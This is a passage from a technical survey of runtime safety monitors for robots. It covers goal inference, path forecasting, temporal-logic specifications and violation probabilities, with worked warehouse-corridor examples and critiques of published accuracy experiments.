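| 6 steps | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 8 steps | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 10 steps | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 12 steps | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| no limit | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With fixed intents, the probability correctly levels off at 0.80, the belief that the bay is the goal. With redrawn intents, every simulated robot is a blend of the two kinds and moves right 73% of the time. It almost always reaches the bay eventually, so the 0.2 chance that the robot is going to the dock nearly disappears from the forecast. Redrawing understates the danger when the robot is close to the bay and overstates it when there is plenty of time left. Lowering the alarm threshold would compensate for the first error but worsen the second.

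A fixed intent doesn't allow for the new orders that real robots sometimes get. As a compromise, each simulated robot can keep its intent but have a small probability at each step of switching to a random one from the list. If that probability is 0.05, the chance of four straight moves into the bay is 0.44, close to the value for a fixed intent.

Later methods have moved away from redrawing. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2023) draw a mission once for each simulated future and keep it throughout. Yin and colleagues split their simulated paths among the goals in proportion to belief, and each path keeps its goal to the end. They allow for changes of goal only when updating the belief. In their 500 simulated trials, the cell that the forecast rated most likely was the robot's actual cell 33% of the time when the belief update assumed a fixed goal, 55% when it allowed switching, and 61% when the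 method also estimated β. Yin and colleagues did not test redrawing, so the argument against it is based on the arithmetic.

A more drastic simplification is to pick the most probable goal and forecast as if it were certain. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for ships in *SKETCH*, and note that it is a good approximation when one goal is far more probable than the rest. Otherwise, it is risky for a safety monitor. If belief in the bay were 0.4 and belief in the dock 0.6, this method would simulate only trips to the dock and put the chance of four straight moves into the bay at about 0.0002, compared with 0.24 when both goals are included.

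### The 2021 accuracy experiments

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested their forecasts on two kinds of movement. The simulated robots followed routes from a probabilistic roadmap planner, which scatters random points over a map, links them and searches the resulting network for a path. These paths are often, but not always, close to the shortest. The maps were grids of 20, 50 or 100 cells a side, with 3 or 5 randomly placed regions, of which a random subset served as obstacles and the rest as targets.

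The human movement came from THÖR, a public dataset of people walking between five goal locations around a room with an obstacle in the middle. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan picked 277 segments of these recordings at random. In both tests, the monitor forecast positions 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead.

They report that the forecasts were useful nearly 70% of the time at 10 steps. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, and it was lower with 5 regions than with 3. Results on the human data were comparable to those on the simulated robots, which they take as partial support for the assumption that people and robots move more or less efficiently. That seems fair, because the human paths were not generated from the model.

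The 70% figure depends on a very lenient definition of success. A forecast counted as correct if it gave the robot's true cell a probability of at least 0.01. With 300 simulated paths, the number used in the timing tests, only three would need to end in that cell.

A forecast can also give a probability of 0.01 to as many as 100 cells at once. If a robot in open space moves to one of four neighbouring cells at each step, it can be in only 36 cells after five steps. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over all 36 would give each 0.028 and never be wrong, even though it contained no information about the goal. After ten steps there are 121 possible cells, so a forecast could still cover most of them. If the robot can also move diagonally, there are 441 possible cells after ten steps, which makes 70% a much better result.

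Whether a monitor gives a warning depends on how much probability its forecast puts on a violation. If a robot enters a forbidden cell to which the monitor had given a probability of 0.02, the forecast counts as correct under the 2021 rule, but no sensible alarm threshold would have produced a warning. A forecast that put 0.9 on the forbidden cell and 0.05 on the cell the robot actually entered would also count as correct, even though it would have caused a false alarm. The 70% therefore cannot be converted into a rate of good warnings.

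The horizons also covered short distances. If the 50 by 50 grid divided the THÖR room evenly, each cell measured about 17 by 38 centimetres. Ten cells in a straight line would then span between 1.7 and 3.8 metres, which takes a few seconds to walk. Over that distance, assuming that the person keeps walking in the same direction may predict their position well, but the 2021 paper does not compare its method with this baseline.

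Its best evidence on this point is the right turn that the monitor forecast while the robot was still travelling straight. A monitor can forecast a turn confidently while several goals are still plausible if the efficient routes to most of them share that next turn. This is a single example, and only a count over many turns would show how often the monitor forecasts a turn correctly and how often it forecasts one that doesn't happen.

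As expected, computation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps and grid cells. Simulating 300 paths took about twice as long for 10 steps as for 5, and about three times as long for 15. Updating the beliefs took nearly four times as long on the 100-by-100 grid as on the 50-by-50 grid, which has a quarter as many cells.

Yin and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a forecast as correct only if the cell rated most likely was the true one. With 500 simulated paths, accuracy was 69 to 78% for a horizon of 10 steps and 46 to 56% for a horizon of 30, depending on the size of the map and the number of candidate goals. These figures average over every step up to the horizon, including the early ones, which are easier to predict. Comparing the averages for 20 and 30 steps implies that accuracy between steps 21 and 30 was only about 25 to 37%. Random guessing among thousands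 of cells would rarely do as well, but a monitor that needs a precise position 30 steps ahead will usually not have it.

They also scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true cell. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.7, and a probability of 0.01, the pass mark in 2021, scores 4.6. Lower scores are better, so a monitor cannot improve its score by spreading thin probabilities over the map. In the 500 trials, the average score over 20 steps was 3.6 for their full method and 10.7 for the version that assumed a fixed goal and a fixed β.

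Similarly lenient scoring is common in research on pedestrians. Many learned methods generate 20 forecasts, and researchers score only the one closest to the truth. A monitor can't do this, because it has to decide before it knows where the person went. Yin and colleagues rescored one such method, SingularTrajectory, on a standard set of pedestrian recordings. In one scene, its error at the end of a 4.8-second forecast was 0.42 metres for the best of 20 forecasts and 2.78 metres on average. Their own method averaged 0.81 metres. The comparison may somewhat favour their method, because they suggest averaging the simulated paths into one for this kind of measure, and an averaged path tends to be closer to the truth than a typical single path.

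### Whether knowing the goal improves longer forecasts

Inferring the goal should help most at long horizons, where extrapolation tends to fail. In 2015, Best and Fitch reported that their goal-based method had benefits over traditional methods for predicting pedestrians' long-term paths. Sankaranarayanan says in his talk that intents "vastly improve upon extrapolation" and allow longer, more accurate forecasts, but the 2021 experiments do not include the comparison needed to support this.

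More recent evidence comes from ships, which broadcast their position and often their destination. In *M³-Former*, Jin and Tang (2026) trained a model on recordings of cargo ships and tankers in Danish waters and tested it with and without the declared destination. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the forecast and actual positions at the end of the forecast.

| Forecast | 1 hour ahead | 4 hours ahead |
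|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 7.19 | 40.18 |
| Learned model without the destination | 2.71 | 14.03 |
| Learned model with the destination | 2.68 | 13.61 |

The benefit of including the destination grows with the forecast horizon, from 1% to 3%, but it is tiny compared with the gap between either learned model and a forecast that assumes constant speed and heading. The model without a destination had the ship's type and size and six hours of its past movement. In busy waters with established routes, those inputs may already provide most of the information the destination would add.

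Gan and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their method compares a ship's recent track with earlier tracks to infer its next key point, such as a strait, a port area or a junction of shipping lanes, and then forecasts the route given that point. They measured error by the mean Fréchet distance, which reflects how far apart the forecast and actual routes get when followed from start to finish. The error was 0.63 with the inferred key point, 0.61 with the true one and 1.86 with none. A key point is closer than a final destination and so determines more of the route ahead, which may explain part of the difference from Jin and Tang's result.

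With a randomly chosen wrong key point, the error was 2.09, worse than with no key point at all. Whether goal inference helps therefore depends on how often it is right and on what kind of error matters. By the Fréchet distance, conditioning on a key point improves the forecast on average if the key point is correct more than about 16% of the time. By mean squared position error, which penalises large misses more heavily, it has to be correct about 52% of the time. The method that Gan and colleagues adopted was correct 95% of the time, well above both thresholds. A monitor might not reach them when watching an intruder, or a robot whose true goal is missing from the hypothesis set.

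An accurate goal inference can still lead to a poor forecast. One version of the ship model identified the next key point correctly 99% of the time, the best result in the study. But its predicted routes had an error of 4.24, more than twice that of the model with no key point. Gan and colleagues attribute this to feeding the key point into a motion model that did not keep goals and movement separate. A monitor's goal inference and its forecast therefore need to be tested separately.

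A monitor can also forecast far ahead without inferring individual goals. *Long-Term Human Motion Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Maps of Dynamics* (Zhu, Rudenko and colleagues, 2025) forecasts up to 60 seconds ahead using maps of how people usually move through each part of a place. On two real-world datasets, the method reduced average position error by up to 50% compared with learning-based methods, and it was most accurate when the map also took the time of day into account. In a warehouse with years of recordings, such a map may forecast ordinary traffic better than goal inference does, but it cannot forecast a trip into a bay that no robot has entered before.

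## Following missions made of many goals

A robot that patrols or makes deliveries all day heads for a new destination every few minutes. A monitor that infers only the next destination has to restart its inference after each arrival and cannot forecast later stops.

Suppose a warehouse has three labelled regions, a dock, a shelf and a bay, each 10 metres from the other two. The assigned specification forbids the bay. One robot shuttles between the dock and the shelf. Another follows an outdated route, going from dock to shelf to bay repeatedly. Both robots drive to the shelf when they leave the dock, so a monitor can predict that destination with near certainty and still be unable to identify which mission the robot is following, even though the outdated route goes to the bay right after the shelf.

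Yoon and Sankaranarayanan designed their 2023 monitor to follow missions made of many goals. Its lower level infers the next region the robot will visit, and its upper level infers the mission. Their running example is a chef in the video game Overcooked. The lower level infers from one stretch of the chef's path that the oven is the next stop, and the upper level may infer from several trips that the chef keeps moving between the oven and one work station.

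The missions are temporal logic formulas, and most describe tasks that never end. For example, □◇dock ∧ □◇shelf requires the robot to keep visiting the dock and the shelf, in any order. The software also accepts ready-made patterns from *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of 22 patterns derived from 245 mission requirements in robotics papers. Some patterns fix the order of visits, and others forbid entering a region, either always or after some event.

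### Two levels of belief

The lower level is a simplified form of the 2021 method. Each hypothesis is that the robot will next reach a particular labelled region, and the remaining cost is the length of the shortest route there that passes through no other labelled region. The monitor updates the probability of each hypothesis after every move, using noisy rationality and Bayes' rule as before.

The upper level turns each mission into a Büchi automaton. Each state is labelled with a region, and the automaton enters that state when the robot reaches the region. The monitor keeps a probability for every state of every automaton, and the probability of a mission is the sum of the probabilities of its states. The monitor updates these probabilities only when the robot reaches a labelled region, so they stay the same during a long drive between them.

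If a mission visits the same place twice, its automaton needs a separate state for each visit. For example, the automaton for a delivery round that repeats dock, shelf, charger, shelf has two "shelf" states. If the monitor starts watching while the robot is at the shelf, it divides its belief between these two states until the robot's next arrival, at the charger or the dock, shows which was correct.

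The table shows Bayes' rule applied to the robot on the outdated route. The hypotheses are the shuttle, the round and a default that permits any sequence of regions. For simplicity, the default gives each of the other two regions a probability of 0.5 at every stop.

| The robot reaches | Shuttle | Round | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock (start) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| shelf | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
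| bay | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| dock | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The default becomes less probable relative to the round at each stop because it spreads its probability over two regions, while the round assigns all of it to the region the robot visits.

The update formula printed in the 2023 paper would not produce this result. It divides the probability of each next state by the total for all next states that carry the observed region's name. If there is only one such state, the result is 1, however unlikely the move was. The round and the default would then each have a belief of 0.5 after the visit to the bay, and completing more rounds would not change this. The software probably weighs the missions against each other. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan attribute the low belief in one group's mission to the high cost of that group's movements, but under the printed formula cost would have almost no effect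 on the choice between missions. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should leave out the division.

### What an endless mission costs

Noisy rationality requires the remaining cost of each mission, but the costs of an endless patrol add up to infinity. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan propose three ways to get a finite number. Their example is a robot that may wait in region p₁ for some time, then must move back and forth between p₁ and p₂ forever. Each trip costs 10 and waiting is free. The automaton has three states: waiting in p₁, in p₂, and back in p₁. The robot must reach the last one, the accepting state, infinitely often.

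**Discounted cost** multiplies the cost of each successive step by a further factor of λ. With λ = 0.5, a robot that leaves at once has a total cost of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10. Waiting one step halves this to 5, and waiting ten steps reduces it to about 0.01. The mission's cost is the limit of these values, which is 0.

This makes the forecast wrong. For a robot waiting in p₁, the total cost of staying is 0, while the total cost of leaving is 20, with 10 for the trip and 10 for the rest of the mission. With β = 1, the probability of leaving is about two in a billion. The monitor would therefore predict that the robot waits forever, which the mission does not allow.

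**Cost to the first accepting state** counts only the moves needed to reach that state, without discounting. Here the robot must go to p₂ and back, so the cost is 20, and delay cannot reduce it. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can compute this cost.

But delay does not increase this cost either. Staying adds 0 to the cost with 20 remaining, and leaving adds 10 with 10 remaining. Both total 20, so each has a probability of 0.5 whatever the value of β. The monitor therefore predicts that even a perfectly efficient robot will stay half the time. Adding a small cost for waiting would solve this. With a waiting cost of 2 per step and β = 1, the probability of leaving rises to 0.88. This measure also excludes everything after the first accepting state, so it gives a patrol a low cost if the first lap has a low cost, even when later laps have high costs.

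**The blended cost** counts the cost in full up to the first accepting state and adds a discounted cost for the rest. If the robot leaves at once, the printed formula gives 20 + 2.5 = 22.5. The formula applies the discount from the start of the run, so waiting still shrinks the second term towards zero. If the discount started at the accepting state instead, the cost would be 30 however long the robot waited, which would remove the incentive to wait.

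Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has the same difficulty with endless tasks. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that discounting favours short-term gains and that very mild discounting makes learning slow and unstable. They maximise the average reward per step instead. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every objective in a broad class, including these missions, can be translated into a long-run average without changing which behaviour is optimal.

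A monitor could not simply replace its cost with such an average, because it has to evaluate individual moves, and a single detour does not change an average taken over an endless run. It would need to calculate how much more cost a robot accumulates from one state than from another, after subtracting the average.

### When the monitor rules a mission out

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan prove that belief in a mission is zero exactly when no continuation of the regions visited so far could satisfy it. If an automaton state can no longer lead to success, its remaining cost is infinite, so the move into it has probability zero. Every state that fits the observed visits and can still lead to success keeps a positive probability. In the table above, belief in the shuttle mission falls to zero at the bay because no later behaviour can undo that visit.

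The probability that the monitor assigns to a pure patrol never falls to zero, because no finite path can rule the patrol out. Kazemi and colleagues call missions of this kind absolute liveness specifications. If the robot is not following the patrol, the monitor can only lower that probability, by an amount that depends on the cost model. If the mission also forbids some regions, one visit to any of them rules it out.

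The same rule makes the monitor fragile. If a tracking error puts the robot in the wrong region once, or the robot cuts through the corner of a region to avoid a pallet, the monitor permanently eliminates the true mission.

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, show how an all-or-nothing method fails in a simulated kitchen. An existing program correctly recognised that a cook was making spaghetti carbonara. When the researchers inserted one stray action, adding milk, the program added vanilla pudding as a second goal. With a different stray action, it returned no explanation at all. The researchers' own method treats such actions as unlikely extras, so the true goal keeps some probability. They derived this property mathematically but had no planning software that could run it. Even without stray actions, their method took an average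 of 23.9 seconds per case, which is slow for monitoring a moving robot, while the older program took 5.1.

The 2023 paper mentions a simpler remedy, intended for robots that change their mission. Like mixing in the 2021 method, it allows a small probability at each step that the robot starts any mission on the list, so belief in a wrongly eliminated mission could rise again. However, this would remove the guarantee that belief in a mission stays at zero after a genuine violation.

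### The tree of future regions

The monitor combines its two levels in a prediction tree. Each branch is a possible sequence of the next D regions, with a probability attached. To sample one branch, the monitor:

1. draws the next region from the lower-level belief;
2. updates the upper-level belief as if the robot had reached that region;
3. draws one mission and one of its automaton states from the updated belief;
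4. simulates D − 1 further steps through that mission's automaton;
5. records the regions in order.

Repeating this many times gives an estimate for each branch. The monitor could instead calculate every branch exactly, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of stops. With six regions, there are at most 216 sequences of three stops, but up to about 60 million sequences of ten.

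Suppose the warehouse robot has just left the dock, and the lower level gives the shelf a probability of 0.9 and the bay 0.1. The three missions are still equally likely. If the robot reaches the shelf, the beliefs update to those in the table, and the chance that the bay comes next is 0.4 for the round plus 0.1 for the default, or 0.5. The branch "shelf, then bay" therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Adding the 0.1 for a direct trip gives a 0.55 chance that the robot enters the bay within two stops. A monitor that predicted only the next destination would put the risk at 0.1.

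The first region on each branch comes from the lower level alone, which uses only the robot's movement. Suppose the robot leaves the shelf along a lane that leads to both the dock and the bay. Even if the upper level gives 90% probability to a mission that goes to the bay next, the lower level may give the dock and the bay equal probability. Using the upper level's forecast as the lower level's starting probabilities would give an earlier warning. But a wrong list of missions would then distort the forecast of the next stop as well, which the present design avoids.

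### Recognising roles in the THÖR recordings

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the two-level monitor on THÖR, the recordings of people in a room they had also used in 2021. Rudenko, Kucner and colleagues (2019) had given the participants roles and tasks so they would walk with a purpose. For the 2023 experiment, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan divided the room into a grid of 100 by 50 cells, labelled six regions p₀ to p₅, and wrote one formula for each of three roles.

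| Role | Regions to keep visiting | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃ | any |
| Laboratory worker | p₀, p₂, p₄ | fixed |
| Utility worker | p₁, p₄ | any |

Each formula also forbade all the other regions. Nine people took part, six as visitors and two as workers. The ninth was an inspector, who walked to extra locations in no particular order to scan codes, a task that none of the three formulas describes.

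Yoon and Sankaranarayanan ran four tests, each with a default hypothesis. In one test, they gave the monitor a single wrong mission. In another, they gave it the three true missions, and in the remaining two they added either three or ten random missions to these. The random missions had the same form as the true ones, with some regions to patrol and others to avoid. They counted how often the monitor rated the true mission most likely, and how often it correctly predicted each of the next three regions.

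When the list contained only a wrong mission, probability shifted to the default. The monitor could not predict later stops, but it predicted the next stop as well as before because the lower level does not use the missions. When the list contained the true missions, the monitor usually identified a person's role after a few visits. Adding random missions reduced its accuracy, but the true mission was still the most probable in every test. It predicted the next three regions well for workers but much less well for visitors. The computation, including the tree, took an average of less than a second on a laptop.

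The random missions were probably easy to reject. If a random mission was equally likely to patrol or forbid each region, it had a one in eight chance of permitting all three of the laboratory worker's regions. About one in ten random missions would then remain candidates after the worker's first full round. Missions that visit the same regions in a different order would be a harder test, as would missions that match the true one except for an occasional trip to a forbidden region.

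The recordings by Rudenko and colleagues were also short. Most of the 13 rounds lasted between four and six minutes, so the experiment does not show how the monitor would perform over a whole working day.

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan attribute the poorer results for visitors to their movement, which was far from the most efficient way to carry out their mission. A more specific reason may be how Rudenko and colleagues ran the recordings. At each goal, a visitor or group took a random card that named the next goal. If each card was equally likely to name any of the other three goals, no method could correctly predict the goal after next more than a third of the time.

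The visitors also made detours around obstacles, other people and a moving robot. These detours could cause errors in the lower level, but they have no direct effect on the upper level, which always uses the shortest distance between two regions. The order of visits does affect the upper level. If one order is 5 units longer than another, then with β = 1 the monitor assigns it a probability about 150 times lower, even though the cards made both orders equally likely.

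### Robots with loosely specified missions

A robot told to visit four places "in any order" may behave much like these visitors. The monitor can still learn which regions belong to the mission, which is useful if one of them is forbidden, but it cannot learn when the robot will go there. If the robot picks its next stop at random from three regions, the risk that it picks the forbidden one stays at about one in three until it sets off. A more definite warning has to come from the lower level during the final leg. A 10-metre leg lasts about half a minute at 0.34 metres per second, the top speed of the robot in the THÖR recordings.

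If a mission leaves the order of visits open, the cost model should reflect that. The designer could set β to 0 in the upper level, which makes all permitted next regions equally likely, or estimate the probabilities from past trips. The lower level can keep a higher β, because a robot that chooses its stops at random may still drive to each one efficiently.

Evidence other than position can also help. Rudenko and colleagues suggest that the reflective vests worn by workers could improve predictions of where the workers will go. *THÖR-MAGNI Act* (2024) adds 8.3 hours of hand-labelled actions to a later set of recordings, and its models use these actions to predict people's paths. In a warehouse, a sensor that detects whether a robot is carrying a load could show which part of a delivery round the robot is on.

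Loose wording causes a separate problem when someone turns it into a formula. Menghi and colleagues examined 441 practical mission requirements and found that most were ambiguous. One of their examples, "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", could mean either order or the kitchen first. If the formula requires the kitchen first but the operator meant either order, the monitor's belief in the true mission drops to zero when the robot starts with the office. If the formula allows either order but the operator meant the kitchen first, the monitor won't detect that starting with the office is a mistake. It is safer to put both readings in the hypothesis set. If the robot repeats the round and always goes to the kitchen first, belief will gradually shift to the stricter reading, but starting with the office even once will rule that reading out.

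## Comparing the forecast with the specification

The monitor now has a belief in each intent and a forecast of the robot's path under each one. It combines them into the violation probability:

V = Σ b(φ) × Pr(the robot breaks its specification within H steps, if its intent is φ)

Here b(φ) is the belief in intent φ, and the sum runs over the whole hypothesis set. In a simulation, V is the share of paths that break the specification. To find those paths, the monitor can reuse the automata that Yoon and Sankaranarayanan built for goal inference. It runs the automaton of the assigned specification along each simulated path and counts the paths that end in the reject state.

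Take the corridor robot after it has driven from cell 4 to cell 6, with a carried-over belief of 0.82 in the bay and 0.18 in the dock. With β = 1 and fixed intents, the probability of two more moves to the right is 0.78 for a robot bound for the bay and 0.01 for one bound for the dock. For a horizon of two steps,

V = 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.64

This covers only half of the specification, "never enter the bay". The other half, "reach the dock", needs more work.

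### Why a missed dock is harder to report than an entered bay

A finite path can show that the robot has entered the bay, but it can't show that the robot has failed to reach the dock unless there is a deadline. Under the definition in *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025), "reach the dock at some point" still counts as monitorable, because the robot can satisfy it by docking. But a monitor can only ever confirm that the robot has met this requirement, and a supervisor needs to know about failure. Many other formulas never get a verdict of either kind. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count of 43 such formulas among 97 from a collection of software specifications.

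A monitor can still report that the robot will fail to dock if it can prove that no route remains. If someone locks the only door on the way, the remaining cost of ◇dock becomes infinite and the verdict immediately becomes "false". This proof holds only if the map is accurate, and the monitor has to withdraw the verdict if the door opens again.

Without such a proof, the monitor can make a judgement from behaviour. Fischer does this without any list of goals. The monitor records which states the system has visited and predicts that it will keep circulating among those it is now repeating. If the corridor robot paces between cells 5 and 6, the prediction for ◇dock is "false", because the dock is not part of the loop. The confidence in this prediction is a likelihood ratio, which compares the best model of the observed movement with any model in which the prediction could be wrong. It equals

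(1 / (1 − p))^m

where p is a lower bound on the probability of any transition the system can make, and m is the number of times the robot has left the less-visited cell of the loop. With p = 0.05, the robot must leave that cell 45 times before the ratio reaches 10.

Fischer proves that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that the confidence then grows without limit. The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so it does not cover a robot ordered to pace fifty times and then dock, unless the recorded state includes the count. Inferring the robot's intent gives a judgement much earlier. After two moves to the right, the monitor already ranks the bay as the more likely goal, but a new order can make that judgement wrong at any time.

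### The corridor with a deadline

A deadline removes most of this difficulty. Give the robot nine moves, counted from cell 4, to reach the dock.

| The robot is in | Moves left | Distance to the dock | Spare moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | open |
| cell 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | open |
| cell 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | open |
| cell 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 | false |

Each move to the right reduces the robot's spare moves by two, because it uses up one move and puts the dock one cell further away. In cell 6 the robot can still dock on time if it turns round immediately. If it goes on to cell 7, it can no longer dock on time, so it has broken its specification before entering anything forbidden.

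The monitor should count the violation at this point of no return, not when the deadline expires. The deadline is still six moves away when the robot reaches cell 7, so if a monitor with a three-step horizon waited for the deadline to expire, it would put the risk of missing it at zero. Counting the violation sooner also gives an earlier warning in cell 6, where V for a one-step horizon is 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.74, although the robot cannot reach the bay in one step.

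The monitor can compute the points of no return before the robot sets off. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) proposed feasible sets, the states from which a system can still meet its specification, given how it moves. Han and colleagues compute these sets in advance for each time step and each combination of requirements still open, so during operation the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the corresponding set. In the corridor, the feasible set is cells 0 to 7 with seven moves left and cells 0 to 6 with six left. For a robot with momentum, the sets would have to include speed as well as position.

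Another way to handle a deadline is to build the countdown into the model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic rules, such as a rule that a car must move off within 10 seconds when the light is green and the way is clear. Its automaton starts counting when the rule begins to apply, returns to idle if the car complies, and enters a violation state if time runs out. The monitor can then compute the probability of a missed deadline as the probability of entering a forbidden state, in the same way as for the bay.

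They learned a model for each driving scenario from 30 recorded runs and raised an alarm when the probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. For a rule about stopping at a yellow light within 10 seconds, the alarm came 15.84 seconds before the violation on average, so it must have sounded more than five seconds before the 10 seconds began. This lead time may overstate how well the method predicts, because the scenarios came from a collection of traffic violations, and a model trained on them could rate a violation as likely from the start of the run.

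Forecasts about deadlines also depend heavily on the rationality coefficient. In cell 6 with seven moves left, a robot bound for the dock has to make six correct moves in a row. With β = 1, the probability that it does so is 0.88⁶ ≈ 0.47, so the forecast risk of a late arrival is 0.53 even if the monitor assigns probability 1 to the dock as the goal. With β = 2, the risk is 0.10. An operator who sets tight deadlines should therefore estimate β from recorded trips.

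If the deadline is a clock time, the monitor also has to update V when the robot does nothing. A robot that breaks down in cell 5 will miss its deadline without making another move. Grosen and colleagues handle this case by making the verdict depend on the current time as well as the recorded events. They also compute the minimum time until a verdict is possible. At the start of the corridor example, "false" is at least three moves away and "true" at least four, so the monitor doesn't need to check for a verdict before the third move.

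### Verdicts as early as the evidence allows

An anticipatory monitor replaces the verdict "open" with "true" or "false" as soon as every possible continuation has the same result. How early that happens depends on which continuations the monitor counts as possible. Without a map, it has to include continuations in which the robot appears at the dock on its next move, so it reports "false" only when the ninth move ends elsewhere. With the map, it reports "false" after the third move.

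*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) studies how such background knowledge lets a monitor reach verdicts earlier. In one of its examples, adapted here to a warehouse, a robot must dock within 10 minutes and stay out of the bay for the first 20. Normally the monitor cannot confirm this before minute 20. But if a docked robot always charges for at least 10 minutes, and it docks at minute 10 without having entered the bay, the monitor can return "true" immediately. With the same assumption, the monitor can return "true" without any sensor in the bay if the robot docks at the start and again at minute 10, and never enters the bay in the first minute.

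Cimatti and colleagues' monitor has a fourth verdict, "out of model", for observations that contradict the assumptions. If the robot drives through what the map shows as a wall, no path on the map fits its movement, and any verdict based on the map is unreliable. Without the fourth verdict, "every continuation fails" would be trivially true because there are no continuations. They also prove that a definite verdict remains valid whatever the monitor observes later. The proof requires the assumptions to stay the same, so it doesn't cover the case where someone reopens the locked door.

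Missions that end need a further distinction between current and permanent results, which Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) draw in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*. A robot on its way to the dock currently violates "reach the dock and never enter the bay", because the mission would fail if it ended now. At the dock, the robot currently satisfies the specification, but it could still drive to the bay. Only entering the bay makes the violation permanent. A supervisor should get an alarm for a permanent violation, while a violation that is only current usually means that the robot has not finished.

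A monitor usually computes these verdicts by turning the formula into a finite-state machine that reads the observations. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) reviews this construction for the three-valued case. The machine can be too large to build when the specification combines many rules. Winkler and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after each observation to keep only the requirements that remain. In the corridor, the formula stays the same until the robot docks, then shrinks to "never enter the bay". At each step, the monitor checks whether any continuation can still satisfy the remaining formula. This method handled 18% more of their test cases than finite-state machines did, and running both in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods worked, the machines were about twice as fast.

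### Estimating risk from noisy observations

So far we have assumed that the robot's cell is known. Real sensors make errors, so the monitor may need a probability distribution over positions as well as over goals.

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an autonomous aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's sensor reports whether the vehicle is to the right of the runway, on it or to the left, and its errors become rarer as the aircraft gets closer. The vehicle starts on the right. Suppose it then stays or drives onto the runway with equal probability, and the next reading is "on the runway". The sensor gives that reading with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is still on the right. Bayes' rule gives

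(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 9/13 ≈ 0.69

as the probability that the vehicle is on the runway.

The monitor then needs the risk in each possible state, such as the probability of a crash within H steps. If that risk were 0.4 with the vehicle on the runway and 0.1 with it still on the right, the overall risk would be 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.31.

The vehicle's driver also makes choices, and there may be no reliable probabilities for them. A Markov decision process, the type of model in the paper's title, represents such choices separately from chance. Junges and colleagues calculate the risk for every way of making the choices and use the highest value. Even after a reassuring third reading, which puts the vehicle on the left, the probability that it is still on the runway is 0.0001 under one set of choices and about 0.029 under another.

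Keeping track of every set of choices can take a lot of memory. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states for which a monitor must store 2^n distributions, which is more than a million for a model with 41 states. Dropping small probabilities is unsafe. In one of their examples, a monitor that rounds a probability of 1/4 down to zero then treats a possible observation as impossible. They instead copy the model once for each observation, send every path that contradicts an observation back to the start, and compute the highest probability of reaching a bad outcome. The computing time grows only polynomially, although the memory needed increases with the length of the record.

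Taking the worst case is reasonable for a driver when the monitor has no information about them, but it would work poorly for a robot's goal. If the monitor took the worst case for every move in the corridor, the risk in cell 7 would be 1 for any robot, even one that had just turned back from the bay. Averaging over inferred intents uses the evidence in the robot's movement, but it relies on the hypothesis set and β.

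The model also needs probabilities. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn them from simulated runs and store each one as an interval instead of a single number. The monitor then calculates the risk using the values in those intervals that make it highest. This helps most with rare events. Suppose 20 robots have passed a junction and none has turned toward the bay. Simple counting would put the probability of that turn at zero, but with intervals the monitor keeps allowing for it until there is good evidence against it. Under their update rule, an initial upper limit of 0.99 with the weight of five observations falls to 0.20 after those 20 robots, and to 0.02 after 200.

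In a test in which one robot tracks another to avoid a collision, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. On a runway model with 1,170 states, the interval model's rates of false alarms and missed violations were close to those of an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. With 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and with 21,520 states the experiment did not finish within 12 hours. The interval model also sometimes underestimated the risk when the researchers withheld relevant variables from the learner, so its tendency to overestimate depends on describing the system in enough detail.

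### A wrong goal and a broken rule

A designer could skip the forecast and have the monitor raise an alarm whenever the inferred goal differs from the assigned one. This alarm often agrees with an alarm on V, but either can fire without the other.

In a version of the corridor example with a charger in cell 5 and no deadline, the monitor initially assigns equal probability to two intents, "go to the dock" and "go to the charger, then the dock". When the robot moves from cell 4 to cell 5, the probability of the second intent rises to 0.88, so under the goal rule the monitor reports that the robot is probably not making the assigned trip. But the detour doesn't break the specification. From the charger, the robot would head back to the dock under either intent, and it would need three wrong moves in a row to enter the bay. For a horizon of three steps, V is therefore 0.12³, or about 0.002.

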